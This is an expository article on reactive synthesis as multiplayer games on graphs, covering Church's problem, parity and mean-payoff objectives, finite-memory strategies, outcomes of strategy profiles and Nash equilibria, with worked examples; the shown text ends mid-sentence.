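# Reactive synthesis with several players: games on graphs, strategy profiles, outcomes and unilateral deviation

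## From a reactive system to a game on a graph

A reactive system continually receives inputs and produces outputs, and is not expected to stop. Bruyère's *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs* gives engine control units, autopilots and medical devices as examples. Such systems have no final answer to check, so the usual idea of a correct program, one that halts with the right answer, does not fit them. Their requirements concern the whole unending run, such as that a reservoir never overflows or that every request eventually gets a reply.

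Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of such a system from a statement of its requirements. The surroundings supply the inputs, the system supplies the outputs, and each can depend on everything that came before. Researchers therefore model the run as a game in which players move a token along the edges of a graph forever. According to *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023), a reference work on the field, these games first appeared in the study of automata and logic and only later became important for checking and constructing programs. The older theory has two players with opposite aims. The multiplayer theory gives each component its own goal, but borrows so much from the two-player case that it makes sense to start there.

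### Church's problem

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church gave a talk on circuit design, which he published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). Church's problem, as Wolfgang Thomas states it in a tutorial, is to find a finite-state procedure that turns any input sequence into an output sequence, letter by letter, so that the two sequences together meet a given specification. The difficulty is that the procedure must commit to each output before the next input arrives.

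A small example from Thomas has one input bit and one output bit per step, and three conditions:

- whenever the input is 1, the output is 1;
- the output never has two 0s in a row;
- if the input contains infinitely many 0s, so does the output.

The system can meet the conditions by answering 1 with 1, and 0 with the opposite of its previous output. A machine with two states can do this, since it only needs to store its last output bit. Copying the input breaks the second condition as soon as two 0s arrive in a row, and always answering 1 breaks the third.

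Büchi and Landweber (1967) solved the general problem in a technical report, *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, which gives an algorithm that decides whether a finite automaton can meet the specification and produces one if so. Most people cite the journal version (Büchi and Landweber, 1969). Büchi and Landweber credit Robert McNaughton with noticing that the problem is a game. One player picks the input bits and the other answers with the output bits, forever, and the output player wins if the resulting pair of sequences meets the specification. A solution to Church's problem is then a winning strategy for the output player. Büchi and Landweber's main theorem is that in every game whose winning condition a finite automaton can express, one of the two players has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out.

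McNaughton also supplied a method for turning nondeterministic automata on infinite sequences into deterministic ones. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) calls this method the crucial ingredient of the proof. Church had not restricted the question to finite-state systems. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that researchers narrowed it to these systems after this success, and that comparatively little work has returned to the wider version.

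The solution was not practical. Specifications were written in monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of time points, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time for that logic. Interest revived with linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli had brought into program verification in 1977. An LTL formula describes a run with operators such as G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("at some moment, now or later") and X ("at the next moment"). Around 1981 Emerson and Wolper each proposed building programs from temporal formulas by finding some run structure that satisfies the formula. Pnueli later explained in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) that this is acceptable only if the environment fully cooperates. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) introduced the modern formulation, which requires the system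 to satisfy the formula against every possible environment, including a hostile one.

The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli recalls that this result gave synthesis a reputation for being intractable and discouraged people from studying it for a long time.

### A dam and its adversary

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) illustrates the two-player case with an automated hydroelectric dam that manages its water level. Each vertex of the graph is a configuration, with names such as Low, Medium, High and Flood, and belongs to one of two players. The dam owns the vertices where it makes a decision. At "High Release?" it chooses whether to let water out, and at "Medium Supply?" and "High Supply?" it chooses whether to deliver electricity. An adversary owns all the other vertices, where the dam waits for rain, a dry spell or a power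 request from the grid operator.

Suppose the dam's only goal is to keep the token away from Flood. At "High Release?" it can release water, which moves the token to Medium, or do nothing, which moves it to High. At High the adversary chooses next. It can keep the token there, send a power request, which lets the dam lower the level by generating power, or move the token to Flood. The dam cannot prevent the rain that causes a flood, so it must never let the token enter High. It can ensure this by releasing water every time the token reaches "High Release?". This is a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that meets the goal whatever the adversary does.

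Flood has an edge back to itself because every play in the model must be infinite, although one might consider the game over at that point. No dam runs forever, but Brice has a good reason for this idealisation. Another sensible goal for the dam is to meet every power request, and nobody can put a useful upper limit on how many will arrive over its working life.

A game like this is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. For every kind of goal discussed below, either the system or its adversary has a winning strategy from any given starting vertex. In *Computer aided synthesis*, Bruyère (2017) derives this property, called determinacy, from a theorem of Martin.

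### When the surroundings are not an enemy

The dam game treats the rain and the grid operator as an adversary to cover the worst case, although rain has no aims and the operator does not want a flood. This is the right choice when the worst case is a burst dam. However, Bruyère calls a fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction of reality" in most situations.

Synthesis can fail for an arbiter, a circuit that hands one shared resource to several clients in turn. Pnueli works through a version with two clients. A client raises its request line, the arbiter raises the matching grant line, the client lowers its request when it has finished, and the arbiter lowers the grant. The arbiter must never give two grants at once, and each client's two lines must agree infinitely often. The synthesis algorithm finds no winning strategy, because a hostile client can keep its request line up after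 receiving the grant, and from then on the arbiter can serve nobody else. The algorithm does find a strategy for the first client's requirement alone, but that strategy never grants the second client anything.

One repair is to add the missing obligation to the model, so that clients must release what they receive. Another is to model each client's objective. If that objective is to finish one job after another, a client that holds on forever blocks the arbiter and defeats its own objective, which is a reason to set this behaviour aside.

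The single adversary fits even less well when there are more components. Brice moves from the dam to the whole electricity system, with an operator, many consumers and several competing producers. They all lose if supply and demand stop matching. But consumers also dislike being cut off, and a private dam company loses money when it cannot sell enough power. A workable protocol has to make it unprofitable for such a company to start generating unasked, at a competitor's expense. The two-player model cannot express this requirement, because the company's only payoff there comes from doing harm.

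A winning strategy, where one exists, is still the stronger guarantee because it holds whatever the other players want, even if the designer has misjudged their motives. A model with several self-interested players can have solutions where the hostile model has none, but its conclusions depend on whether the designer has described their interests correctly.

### The formal model

Bruyère defines an arena as a tuple A = (Π, V, (Vᵢ)ᵢ∈Π, E), in which

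- Π contains the players, of whom there are finitely many;
- V contains the vertices, again finitely many, and E ⊆ V × V contains the edges, at least one of which leaves each vertex;
- the sets Vᵢ divide V among the players, so that each vertex has exactly one owner.

A play is an infinite path ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂…, where each (ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁) is an edge. A history is a non-empty finite path, the part of a play so far. The owner of the current vertex picks the next edge. Many plays that matter in practice are lassos, which consist of a history h followed by a cycle g repeated forever and are written hg^ω.

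An arena becomes a game once every player i has a payoff function payᵢ, which assigns a real number to each play. Player i prefers ρ to ρ′ when payᵢ(ρ) > payᵢ(ρ′). If payᵢ takes only the values 0 and 1, the plays with payoff 1 form player i's objective Ωᵢ, and these are the plays that player i wins. A game is zero-sum if it has two players and pay₂ = −pay₁. Brice cautions that players are abstract objects, and that saying a player "wants" something is shorthand for a statement about its payoff function.

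### Who plays, and when

The first modelling decision is which components count as players. A component should be a player if it makes choices and has a goal that those choices can help achieve. Merging two components into one player assumes that they share a goal and coordinate perfectly, while keeping them separate assumes that each decides for itself. For example, two dams might reasonably be one player if they have the same owner, but should be separate players if their owners are rivals.

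In a two-player game, the weather can be treated as part of the adversary. A game with several dams on one river has no single adversary, because rain that harms one operator may help another. Making the weather a player with the same payoff in every play does not work either. Such a player can never gain by changing its behaviour, so a test that only checks whether some player could gain will accept any weather, including permanent, convenient sunshine. The sound options are to treat the weather as an opponent of the component whose safety is in question, or to give it probabilities, which requires a richer kind of game.

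The arenas defined above are turn-based, meaning that one player moves at each vertex and everyone sees the move. In a concurrent game, all players choose actions at the same time, without seeing each other's current choices, and the combination of actions determines the next vertex. This affects what a player can guarantee. In Büchi and Landweber's version of Church's game, the input player moves first at each step, and the output player answers after seeing that move. The output player can therefore ensure that each output bit equals the input bit of the same step by copying it. If the output player had to choose before the input player or at the same time, it could not guarantee this.

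Turn-based games suit protocols in which messages alternate and controllers that respond to events. Their theory is simpler, and determinacy holds without randomness in the strategies. Concurrent games suit circuits on a common clock, or companies that submit bids before a shared deadline. Brice notes that they are more general, since a turn-based game is a concurrent game in which only one player's action matters at each vertex. Modelling simultaneous choices as turns wrongly gives the player who moves second knowledge that the real component would not have.

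### Winning, or scoring

The last step is to decide what each player is trying to achieve. The table lists the usual choices. Its third column shows whether the payoff is prefix-independent, meaning that it stays the same when a finite beginning is added to or removed from the play.

| Objective or payoff | What counts | Prefix-independent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The play visits a target vertex at least once | No | A device finishes starting up |
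| Safety | The play never visits a bad vertex | No | The dam never floods |
| Büchi | The play visits target vertices infinitely often | Yes | A robot keeps delivering parcels |
| Co-Büchi | The play visits bad vertices only finitely often | Yes | A network eventually stops reporting faults |
| Parity | The smallest priority seen infinitely often is even | Yes | Ranked duties |
| Mean payoff | The long-run average of the edge weights | Yes | Average output of a plant |
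| Discounted sum | The sum of the weights, with later ones counting for less | No | Returns that matter more when they come early |
| Steps to a target | The number of edges before the first visit (a cost) | No | Response time |

A parity objective gives every vertex a whole-number priority, possibly a different one for each player. Brice motivates it with a delivery robot that serves an apartment block and a castle whose owner pays for premium service. If castle parcels keep arriving forever, the robot must deliver to the castle infinitely often. Its duty to the apartment block takes the same form but applies only if castle parcels stop arriving. If the robot visits the castle only with a parcel on board, these priorities express the goal: 0 for a delivery to the castle, 1 for the arrival of a castle parcel, 2 for a delivery to the apartments, 3 for the arrival of an apartment parcel, and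 4 for everything else. If castle parcels keep arriving and the robot never delivers them, 1 is the smallest priority that recurs forever, and the robot loses however often it delivers to the apartments.

Whether a player wins depends only on the vertices that the play visits infinitely often. Bruyère gives a two-player example in which the play goes through v₀ and v₁ once and then repeats v₀, v₂, v₃ forever. In the repeated part, player 1's priorities are 1, 0 and 2, and player 1 wins because the smallest is 0. Player 2's priorities are 1, 2 and 2, and player 2 loses because the smallest is 1. Vertex v₁ has priority 0 for player 2, who would win if the play kept returning there, but the play visits it only once.

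Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two priorities. Büchi uses 0 on the targets and 1 elsewhere, and co-Büchi uses 1 on the bad vertices and 2 elsewhere. Much of the theory concentrates on parity because any objective that a finite automaton can express reduces to it. The convention varies between papers. Bruyère's 2017 survey uses the largest recurring priority to determine whether a play satisfies the objective, while her later survey and Brice's thesis use the smallest. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts one convention into the other.

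Yes-or-no objectives suit hard requirements. They have nothing to say about how much energy a system uses or how long a client waits, and for that one needs numbers. For mean payoff, each edge carries a weight wᵢ for each player i, and

payᵢ(ρ) = lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · [wᵢ(ρ₀, ρ₁) + wᵢ(ρ₁, ρ₂) + … + wᵢ(ρₙ₋₁, ρₙ)].

Mean payoff uses the lower limit because the running averages may not converge. On a lasso they converge to the average weight around the cycle, which is the payoff. Brice's example is a solar plant that makes hydrogen, where stopping to clean the equipment reduces output now but can raise the average over the years. But mean payoff ignores any finite stretch of time, so a plant that stands idle for its first thirty years and then runs perfectly gets the same score as one that ran perfectly from the start.

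A discounted sum corrects this by multiplying the weight of the k-th edge (counting from zero) by βᵏ, for a fixed β between 0 and 1, so that earlier gains count for more. But discounting makes questions about exact totals hard. Given rational numbers a, b, t and β, does some infinite sequence of a's and b's have discounted sum exactly t? Brice lists the decidability of this problem as a long-standing open question, and shows that finding equilibria with prescribed payoffs in discounted games is at least as hard. When the aim is to reach a target quickly, the natural choice is to count the steps taken to reach it, which players minimise rather than maximise.

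### From a temporal formula to a parity objective

Engineers tend to write requirements as sentences or LTL formulas, but the solving algorithms require priorities on vertices. A deterministic automaton is used to get from one to the other. It reads the play one vertex at a time and keeps track of the information about the past that is needed to evaluate the formula.

The requirement "every request is eventually granted" is G(request → F grant) in LTL. In a game for this requirement, a client and a server take turns moving on a graph with four vertices. The server owns *ask*, where the client has just made a request, and *quiet*, where it has not. From either vertex, the server moves to *grant* or *hold*. The client owns *grant* and *hold*, and moves from either to *ask* or *quiet*. The play starts at *hold*.

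No choice of priorities on these four vertices can express the requirement. Compare two plays:

- *hold*, *quiet*, *hold*, *quiet*, and so on forever;
- *hold*, *ask*, *hold*, *quiet*, *hold*, *quiet*, and so on forever.

Both visit exactly *hold* and *quiet* infinitely often, so any parity objective accepts both or rejects both. But the first satisfies the formula because no request is made, while the second violates it because a request is never answered.

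The automaton that separates them has two states, *clear* and *pending*. Reading *grant* moves it to *clear*, reading *ask* moves it to *pending*, and reading *quiet* or *hold* leaves the state unchanged. *Clear* has priority 0 and *pending* has priority 1. If the automaton is in *clear* infinitely often, every request is eventually granted. Otherwise, it stays in *pending* from some point on, and some request is never granted.

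Running the automaton alongside the graph gives a new arena, the product. Its vertices are pairs (v, q) of an old vertex and the automaton's state after reading it. There is an edge from (v, q) to (v′, q′) when the old graph has an edge from v to v′ and the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading v′. Each pair (v, q) has the owner of v and the priority of q. In this example the product has eight pairs, six of which a play can reach from (*hold*, *clear*). Among these six, *quiet* and *hold* each appear twice, once with a request pending and once without, while *ask* appears only with *pending* and *grant* only with *clear*. The requirement is now a parity objective on an ordinary arena, and the server wins by moving to *grant* whenever a request is pending.

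In general the product has up to |V| · |Q| vertices, where Q is the set of automaton states. If several players have formulas of their own, each formula adds an automaton, and the sizes multiply. Even a single requirement can need a large automaton. With n clients instead of one, the automaton has to record which of them are waiting, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. For an arbitrary LTL formula the growth can be doubly exponential. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic.

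The second step is needed because a nondeterministic automaton may guess what comes later in the sequence, and in a game what comes later depends on the other players. The automaton has to commit to a guess before the continuation is known, and a guess that suits one continuation can be wrong for another. This difficulty is smaller for simple formulas. For requirements of the form "p holds at every moment", Pnueli cites a result of Ramadge and Wonham that a controller takes only linear time to construct.

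### Checking a design and constructing one

Once the game is defined, we can pose two problems on it. Verification checks whether a given design is acceptable, while synthesis finds an acceptable design or shows that none exists. Pnueli compares them to checking and computing a square root, since one multiplication is enough to check that y is the square root of x, but finding y requires an algorithm.

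Büchi and Landweber already kept the two apart, and their paper shows how they connect. A method for checking whether a given finite automaton meets a specification was available before their theorem. From it one gets a crude synthesis method for free: list all finite automata and check them one after another. If a solution exists, the search finds it. If none exists, the search never ends, and at no point does anyone learn that it is hopeless. Their theorem removes this problem. Since one of the two players must have a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out, one can search for the system's strategy and for the adversary's strategy in alternation, and one of the searches has to succeed. (Nobody would build a tool this way, but it explains why determinacy is worth having.)

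With several players, verification usually applies to a full set of strategies, one for each player. It checks whether the resulting play meets the requirements and whether any player would do better by acting differently. Synthesis is the problem of finding a set of strategies that passes both checks. Pnueli thought engineers could use synthesis to build small blocks whose efficiency is not critical and to find out early that a specification is impossible to meet. The second use helps even people who plan to write all their code by hand.

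### Common modelling errors

The simplest modelling mistake is a vertex with no outgoing edge. The definition forbids it because a play that gets there cannot continue, and the usual remedy is to add an edge from the vertex to itself. Deleting the vertex and the edges that lead to it is often wrong, because if an opponent owned one of those edges, the deletion removes a danger from the model. With the loop added, a controller that jams and then idles forever satisfies "never flood", so if a jam should count as a failure, the modeller has to mark that vertex as bad.

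Pnueli separates two kinds of goal that no system can guarantee. "Grant and do not grant" is inconsistent, so no play satisfies it. "Grant now exactly if a request comes at the next step" is consistent, and many plays satisfy it, but a system could guarantee it only by foreseeing the future. In a two-player game, the algorithm reports in both cases that the system has no winning strategy. In a multiplayer game, an inconsistent goal can pass unnoticed, because its owner gets payoff 0 in every play and so never gains by deviating from any strategy profile. A goal that every play satisfies has the same effect. Checking before any analysis that each player's goal is met by at least one play and violated by at least one other detects both problems. For parity objectives, this means searching for suitable lassos, which takes polynomial time. Conflicts between players' goals are not errors, since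 they are the reason for having several players.

Conditional goals can go wrong in a way that this search will not catch. The delivery robot's basic duty is to deliver infinitely often *if* parcels keep arriving. If the graph contains a move that lets the robot lock the warehouse door, then locking it is a winning strategy, because parcels stop arriving and the robot meets its objective without delivering any. The fix is to change the arena rather than the objective, so that the robot owns no edge that can stop parcels from arriving.

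## Strategies, profiles and the single play they produce

An arena determines which moves the players have, and the payoffs determine which plays they prefer. A strategy for player i gives the player's next move after every history that ends at one of their vertices. Formally, it is a function σᵢ : Histᵢ → V, where Histᵢ is the set of histories that end in Vᵢ and σᵢ(hv) must be a successor of v. A play is compatible with σᵢ if every move player i makes in it follows σᵢ.

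This definition lets a strategy use the past in any way. For example, a player's move could depend on whether the token has visited some vertex a prime number of times. Brice notes that a physical computer cannot in general carry out such strategies, so controller designers look for simpler ones. The simplest are memoryless, meaning that σᵢ(hv) = σᵢ(h′v) for all histories hv and h′v that end at the same vertex v. Each player has finitely many memoryless strategies, and their number is the product of the numbers of edges leaving each of the player's vertices.

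### Strategies as machines

A finite-memory strategy is one that a Mealy machine can carry out, which is a finite automaton with outputs. Main (2023), in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, defines a machine for player i as a tuple (M, m₀, up, nxt), in which

- M is a finite set of memory states and m₀ ∈ M is the initial one;
- up : M × V → M gives the new memory state after the machine reads a vertex;
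- nxt : M × Vᵢ → V gives the move at each of player i's vertices.

The machine reads every vertex of the play, including those of other players. We extend the update function to sequences by setting ûp(ε) = m₀ for the empty sequence ε and ûp(hv) = up(ûp(h), v). The machine then defines the strategy σᵢ(hv) = nxt(ûp(h), v). The memory state used at v therefore summarises what came before v, and the machine updates its memory with v afterwards. A memoryless strategy needs only one memory state.

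Some authors let the machine read edges instead of vertices. Both versions can express the same strategies on a finite arena, but according to Main, translating a machine that reads edges into one that reads vertices can multiply the number of memory states by the size of the arena.

*Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe, 2012) includes a small graph with vertices A, B, C and D. Player 2 owns B and can move the token from there to A or C. Player 1 owns the other vertices and can move from A to B or D, but from C and D only to B. The edges C→B and D→B have weight 3, A→D has weight 2, and the rest have weight 1. Suppose player 2 wants to alternate at B, going to C the first time, A the second, C the third and so on. No memoryless strategy does this, but a machine with two memory states, p and q, does. It starts in p, switches state whenever it reads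 B, and moves from B to C in state p and to A in state q.

### Why a profile fixes exactly one play

A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for each player. If all the strategies are pure, exactly one play from a given starting vertex v₀ is compatible with σ. This follows by induction on n, which shows that for every n exactly one history with n steps from v₀ is compatible with σ.

We show by induction that for every n there is exactly one compatible history with n steps. For n = 0, it is v₀. Suppose h = v₀…vₙ is the only compatible history with n steps, and let i be the player who owns vₙ. Adding the vertex σᵢ(h) to h gives a compatible history with n + 1 steps. It is the only one, because removing the last vertex from any such history leaves a compatible history with n steps, which must be h, and σᵢ then determines the last vertex. Each history extends the previous one, so together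 they form an infinite path. This path is the only compatible play, because every prefix of a compatible play is a compatible history.

This path is the outcome of σ from v₀, which Bruyère writes ⟨σ⟩ᵥ₀. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) defines the outcome for two players by the same step-by-step construction. The argument also holds for strategies with unlimited memory and for concurrent games, where a pure profile gives exactly one combination of actions after each history.

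### Computing the outcome

An infinite path is no use to an algorithm unless it has a finite description. When all the strategies have finite memory, one can find such a description by running the machines side by side. The procedure keeps a combined state (v, m₁, …, mₙ), consisting of the current vertex and each machine's memory state. At each step it

1. looks up the move of the player who owns v;
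2. updates every machine with v;
3. moves the token;
4. stops if the new combined state has occurred before.

Suppose that in the four-vertex graph player 1 always moves from A to B, player 2 uses the alternating machine, and play starts at D. Player 1 has only one memory state, so the table omits it.

| Step | Vertex | Player 2's memory | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | p | B |
| 1 | B | p | C |
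| 2 | C | q | B |
| 3 | B | q | A |
| 4 | A | p | B |
| 5 | B | p | (same as step 1) |

The token returns to B at step 3, but the memory has changed, so the next move is different and the cycle is not yet complete. At step 5 both vertex and memory match step 1. Since each combined state determines the next one, the play repeats from step 1 onwards, and the outcome is the lasso D(BCBA)^ω, with stem D and cycle BCBA.

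The procedure always stops because there are only N = |V| · |M₁| · … · |Mₙ| combined states, so at least two of the N + 1 states at steps 0 to N are equal. Here N is 4 · 1 · 2 = 8, and the repeat came at step 5. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, runs pairs of machines in the same way for repeated games, where both players choose actions at once in every round. The joint sequence again eventually becomes periodic.

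Sometimes the procedure needs all N steps. For example, suppose three players each own one vertex of a three-vertex ring, and each vertex has a single outgoing edge, so the play can only go round the ring. If the players' machines count the vertices they read modulo 2, 5 and 7, the combined state first repeats after 3 · 2 · 5 · 7 = 210 steps. The resulting lasso is correct but seventy times longer than necessary. The product also grows quickly with the number of players. Twenty machines with two memory states each have over a million joint memory states. The bound drops to |V| · |M| if all players' strategies run on one shared memory M, as in the strategy profiles that Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) define in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*.

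Conversely, every lasso is the outcome of some finite-memory profile. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) constructs machines that follow a given lasso using a separate memory state for each step. If the lasso repeats an edge, each occurrence gets its own state, because the play may continue differently after each.

Finite machines cannot produce other plays, and this can matter. Suppose player 2 must visit C infinitely often while keeping the long-run average price as low as possible, and player 1 always moves from A to B. A cycle with k visits to A and one to C has 2k + 2 edges and a total price of 2k + 4, so its average is 1 + 1/(k + 1). Increasing k lowers the average, but every lasso that keeps returning to C averages more than 1. Player 2 can achieve an average of exactly 1 by visiting A once before the first visit to C, twice before the second, and so on. This strategy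 requires counting without limit, so no Mealy machine can implement it.

### Reading payoffs off the cycle

A prefix-independent payoff can be computed from one pass through the cycle. In D(BCBA)^ω, the edges of the cycle have weights 1, 3, 1 and 1, so the mean payoff, which player 2 wants to keep low, is 6/4 = 1.5.

For a parity objective, suppose a player's priorities are 2 at A, 3 at B, 1 at C and 0 at D. The smallest priority on the cycle is 1, which is odd, so this player loses despite the 0 at D. If player 2 always moved from B to A instead, the outcome would be D(BA)^ω. The smallest priority on the cycle would then be 2, and this player would win.

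Other payoffs depend on the stem as well as the cycle. For reachability, it is enough to check the stem and one turn of the cycle, since a vertex that has not appeared by then never will. In Brihaye and colleagues' game, player 1 wants to reach C with the smallest total weight, which is 3 + 1 = 4 on this play. For a discounted sum, the repeated turns of the cycle form a geometric series. If the stem, including the edge into the cycle, has s edges and discounted sum S, and one turn of the cycle has c edges and discounted sum T, counted from the start of the turn, then the total is S + βˢ · T/(1 − βᶜ). With β = 1/2, the example has S = 3 and T = 23/8, so the total is 68/15, or about 4.53.

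### The seven-vertex game

Bruyère uses a game with seven vertices, which is small enough to list every play. The play starts at v₀, which belongs to player 2, who moves to v₁ or v₂, both of which belong to player 1. From v₁ player 1 moves to v₃, where both players get 2, or to v₄, where both get 0. From v₂ player 1 moves to v₅ or v₆, and both players get 1 either way. Each of the last four vertices has only one outgoing edge, which leads back to itself.

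Player 1 has 2 · 2 = 4 memoryless strategies and player 2 has two, so there are eight profiles. Payoffs are in the order (player 1, player 2).

| Profile | Player 2 at v₀ | Player 1 at v₁ | Player 1 at v₂ | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ | v₃ | v₅ | v₀v₁v₃^ω | (2, 2) |
| 2 | v₁ | v₃ | v₆ | v₀v₁v₃^ω | (2, 2) |
| 3 | v₁ | v₄ | v₅ | v₀v₁v₄^ω | (0, 0) |
| 4 | v₁ | v₄ | v₆ | v₀v₁v₄^ω | (0, 0) |
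| 5 | v₂ | v₃ | v₅ | v₀v₂v₅^ω | (1, 1) |
| 6 | v₂ | v₃ | v₆ | v₀v₂v₆^ω | (1, 1) |
| 7 | v₂ | v₄ | v₅ | v₀v₂v₅^ω | (1, 1) |
| 8 | v₂ | v₄ | v₆ | v₀v₂v₆^ω | (1, 1) |

Only one history from v₀ leads to each vertex where a player has a choice, so allowing memory adds no strategies, and these eight are the game's only pure profiles.

Eight profiles produce only four plays. Profiles 5 and 7 have the same outcome because they differ only at v₁, which the token never visits. But player 2's incentive to stay with v₂ differs between them, because moving to v₁ would lead to a payoff of 2 in profile 5 and 0 in profile 7. Player 1's unused choice of v₄ works as a threat, and whether it makes the profile stable depends on comparing payoffs like these.

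Chen gives an example in which machines play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. The "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A machine with two states can play this strategy. Two such machines cooperate forever and never enter their second state. Replacing one of them with a one-state machine that always cooperates leaves the play and the payoffs unchanged, but it removes the punishment, so the other player can now gain by defecting.

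### When there is no single play

The uniqueness proof assumes that every player has a strategy, that every strategy gives exactly one move, and that no move depends on chance. If any of these assumptions fails, the result is not a single play.

When every player except i has a fixed strategy, the histories consistent with this partial profile σ₋ᵢ form a tree that branches only at player i's vertices. *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games* (2021) calls the two-player version the strategic tree. The tree's infinite branches are the plays that player i can bring about while the others keep their strategies, so finding a profitable deviation means finding a branch that player i prefers to the current play. In the seven-vertex game, fixing player 1's choices from profile 7 leaves player 2 with two branches, with payoffs 0 and 1. Fixing player 2's choice of v₂ instead leaves player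 1 with the branches through v₅ and v₆, and the tree does not contain v₁.

The tree is infinite, but if the other players' strategies have finite memory, a finite graph describes it. Each vertex of this graph pairs a vertex of the game with the memory states of the other players' machines, and only player i still has choices to make. Ummels and Wojtczak use this construction for games that also include chance moves. If every branch of the tree reaches a certain target, then all branches reach it within some fixed number of steps, whatever player i does. This follows from Kőnig's lemma, because the part of the tree before the target is finitely branching and has no infinite branch, so it is finite.

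A strategy may also permit several moves. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) defines a multi-strategy as a function from histories to non-empty sets of moves. A multi-strategy produces a set of plays and is judged by the worst of them. In the seven-vertex game, if player 2 moves to v₁, permitting both v₃ and v₄ lowers player 1's guaranteed payoff from 2 to 0. If player 2 moves to v₂, permitting both v₅ and v₆ does not lower it. According to *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), this freedom lets a controller cope when an action is briefly unavailable and lets engineers combine multi-strategies for different specifications. Brice adds that a protocol may leave its users some room in how they apply it.

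A nondeterministic Mealy machine can describe this freedom. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) points out that one such machine can represent infinitely many strategies. In the four-vertex graph, a machine with a single memory state that permits both moves at B represents every strategy of player 2, including the one that counts without limit.

When players randomise, a strategy profile produces a probability distribution over plays instead of a single play. In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) define a randomised strategy as a function that assigns each history a distribution over next vertices. The probability that the play begins with a given history is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Suppose that in the seven-vertex game player 2 tosses a fair coin at v₀ to choose between v₁ and v₂, and player 1 chooses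 v₃ with probability 3/4 at v₁ and always chooses v₅ at v₂. The plays ending in v₃, v₄ and v₅ then have probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and each player's expected payoff is 2 · 3/8 + 0 · 1/8 + 1 · 1/2 = 1.25. Chance moves in the arena also produce a distribution over plays, even if every player's strategy is pure.

If player 2 tosses a fair coin at every visit to B and player 1 always moves from A to B, there are infinitely many tosses and every single play has probability 0, so the useful probabilities are those of sets of plays. With probability 1, the token visits both A and C infinitely often and the average price is 1.5. The alternating machine achieved the same with two memory states, but the coin-tossing strategy needs only one. Alluwaym and colleagues use randomness in this way to keep visiting every vertex in a part of the arena without using memory.

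*Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) classifies machines that implement randomised strategies by whether their initial memory state, moves or memory updates are random. With unlimited memory, one can often convert a machine of one class into a machine of another, but with finite memory the classes differ in which strategies they can express. How much memory a randomised strategy needs therefore depends on the kind of machine.

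## Checking a profile by changing one strategy at a time

The outcome of a pure profile determines each player's payoff, but it does not settle whether the players have reason to keep to their strategies. Suppose that player i replaces σᵢ with another strategy σ′ᵢ while everyone else keeps theirs. This is a unilateral deviation. It creates a new profile (σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) with an outcome of its own, and it is profitable if

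payᵢ(⟨σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩ᵥ₀) > payᵢ(⟨σ⟩ᵥ₀).

A profile is a Nash equilibrium from v₀ if no player has a profitable deviation. John Nash introduced the notion in 1950. Bruyère likens an equilibrium to a contract that nobody wants to break if the others follow it. A strategy of player i is a best response to σ₋ᵢ if no other strategy gives player i a higher payoff against σ₋ᵢ. Equivalently, a profile is a Nash equilibrium if and only if every strategy in it is a best response to the other players' strategies.

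Because the inequality is strict, a switch that leaves player i's payoff unchanged does not count against the profile, even if it lowers every other player's payoff. Players who keep their strategies may still change their moves in response to a deviation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a grim-trigger player who starts defecting after the other player defects is still following the same strategy. The payoff from a deviation therefore depends on how the other players' fixed strategies respond to it.

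### The eight profiles

In the seven-vertex game, player 2 chooses at v₀ and player 1 at v₁ and v₂. The table shows the best payoff each player can get by keeping or changing their own strategy while the other player's stays fixed.

| Profile | Moves at v₀, v₁, v₂ | Payoffs | Best for player 1 | Best for player 2 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁, v₃, v₅ | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
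| 2 | v₁, v₃, v₆ | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | v₁, v₄, v₅ | (0, 0) | 2, by v₁ → v₃ | 1, by v₀ → v₂ | No |
| 4 | v₁, v₄, v₆ | (0, 0) | 2, by v₁ → v₃ | 1, by v₀ → v₂ | No |
| 5 | v₂, v₃, v₅ | (1, 1) | 1 | 2, by v₀ → v₁ | No |
| 6 | v₂, v₃, v₆ | (1, 1) | 1 | 2, by v₀ → v₁ | No |
| 7 | v₂, v₄, v₅ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | v₂, v₄, v₆ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Profiles 5 and 7 have the same outcome but get different verdicts, because only profile 7 includes player 1's threat to play v₄. Player 1 would lose two points by carrying out the threat, but the definition does not require that player 1 would really do so.

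### Searching for a better path

In most games a player has infinitely many alternative strategies, some of which need unlimited memory, so nobody can list them. If the other players use finite machines, however, the finite graph from the previous section reduces the problem to a game with one player. In such a game, as Bruyère points out in the 2017 survey, a strategy is nothing else than a play. A search for a better strategy is then a search for a better path:

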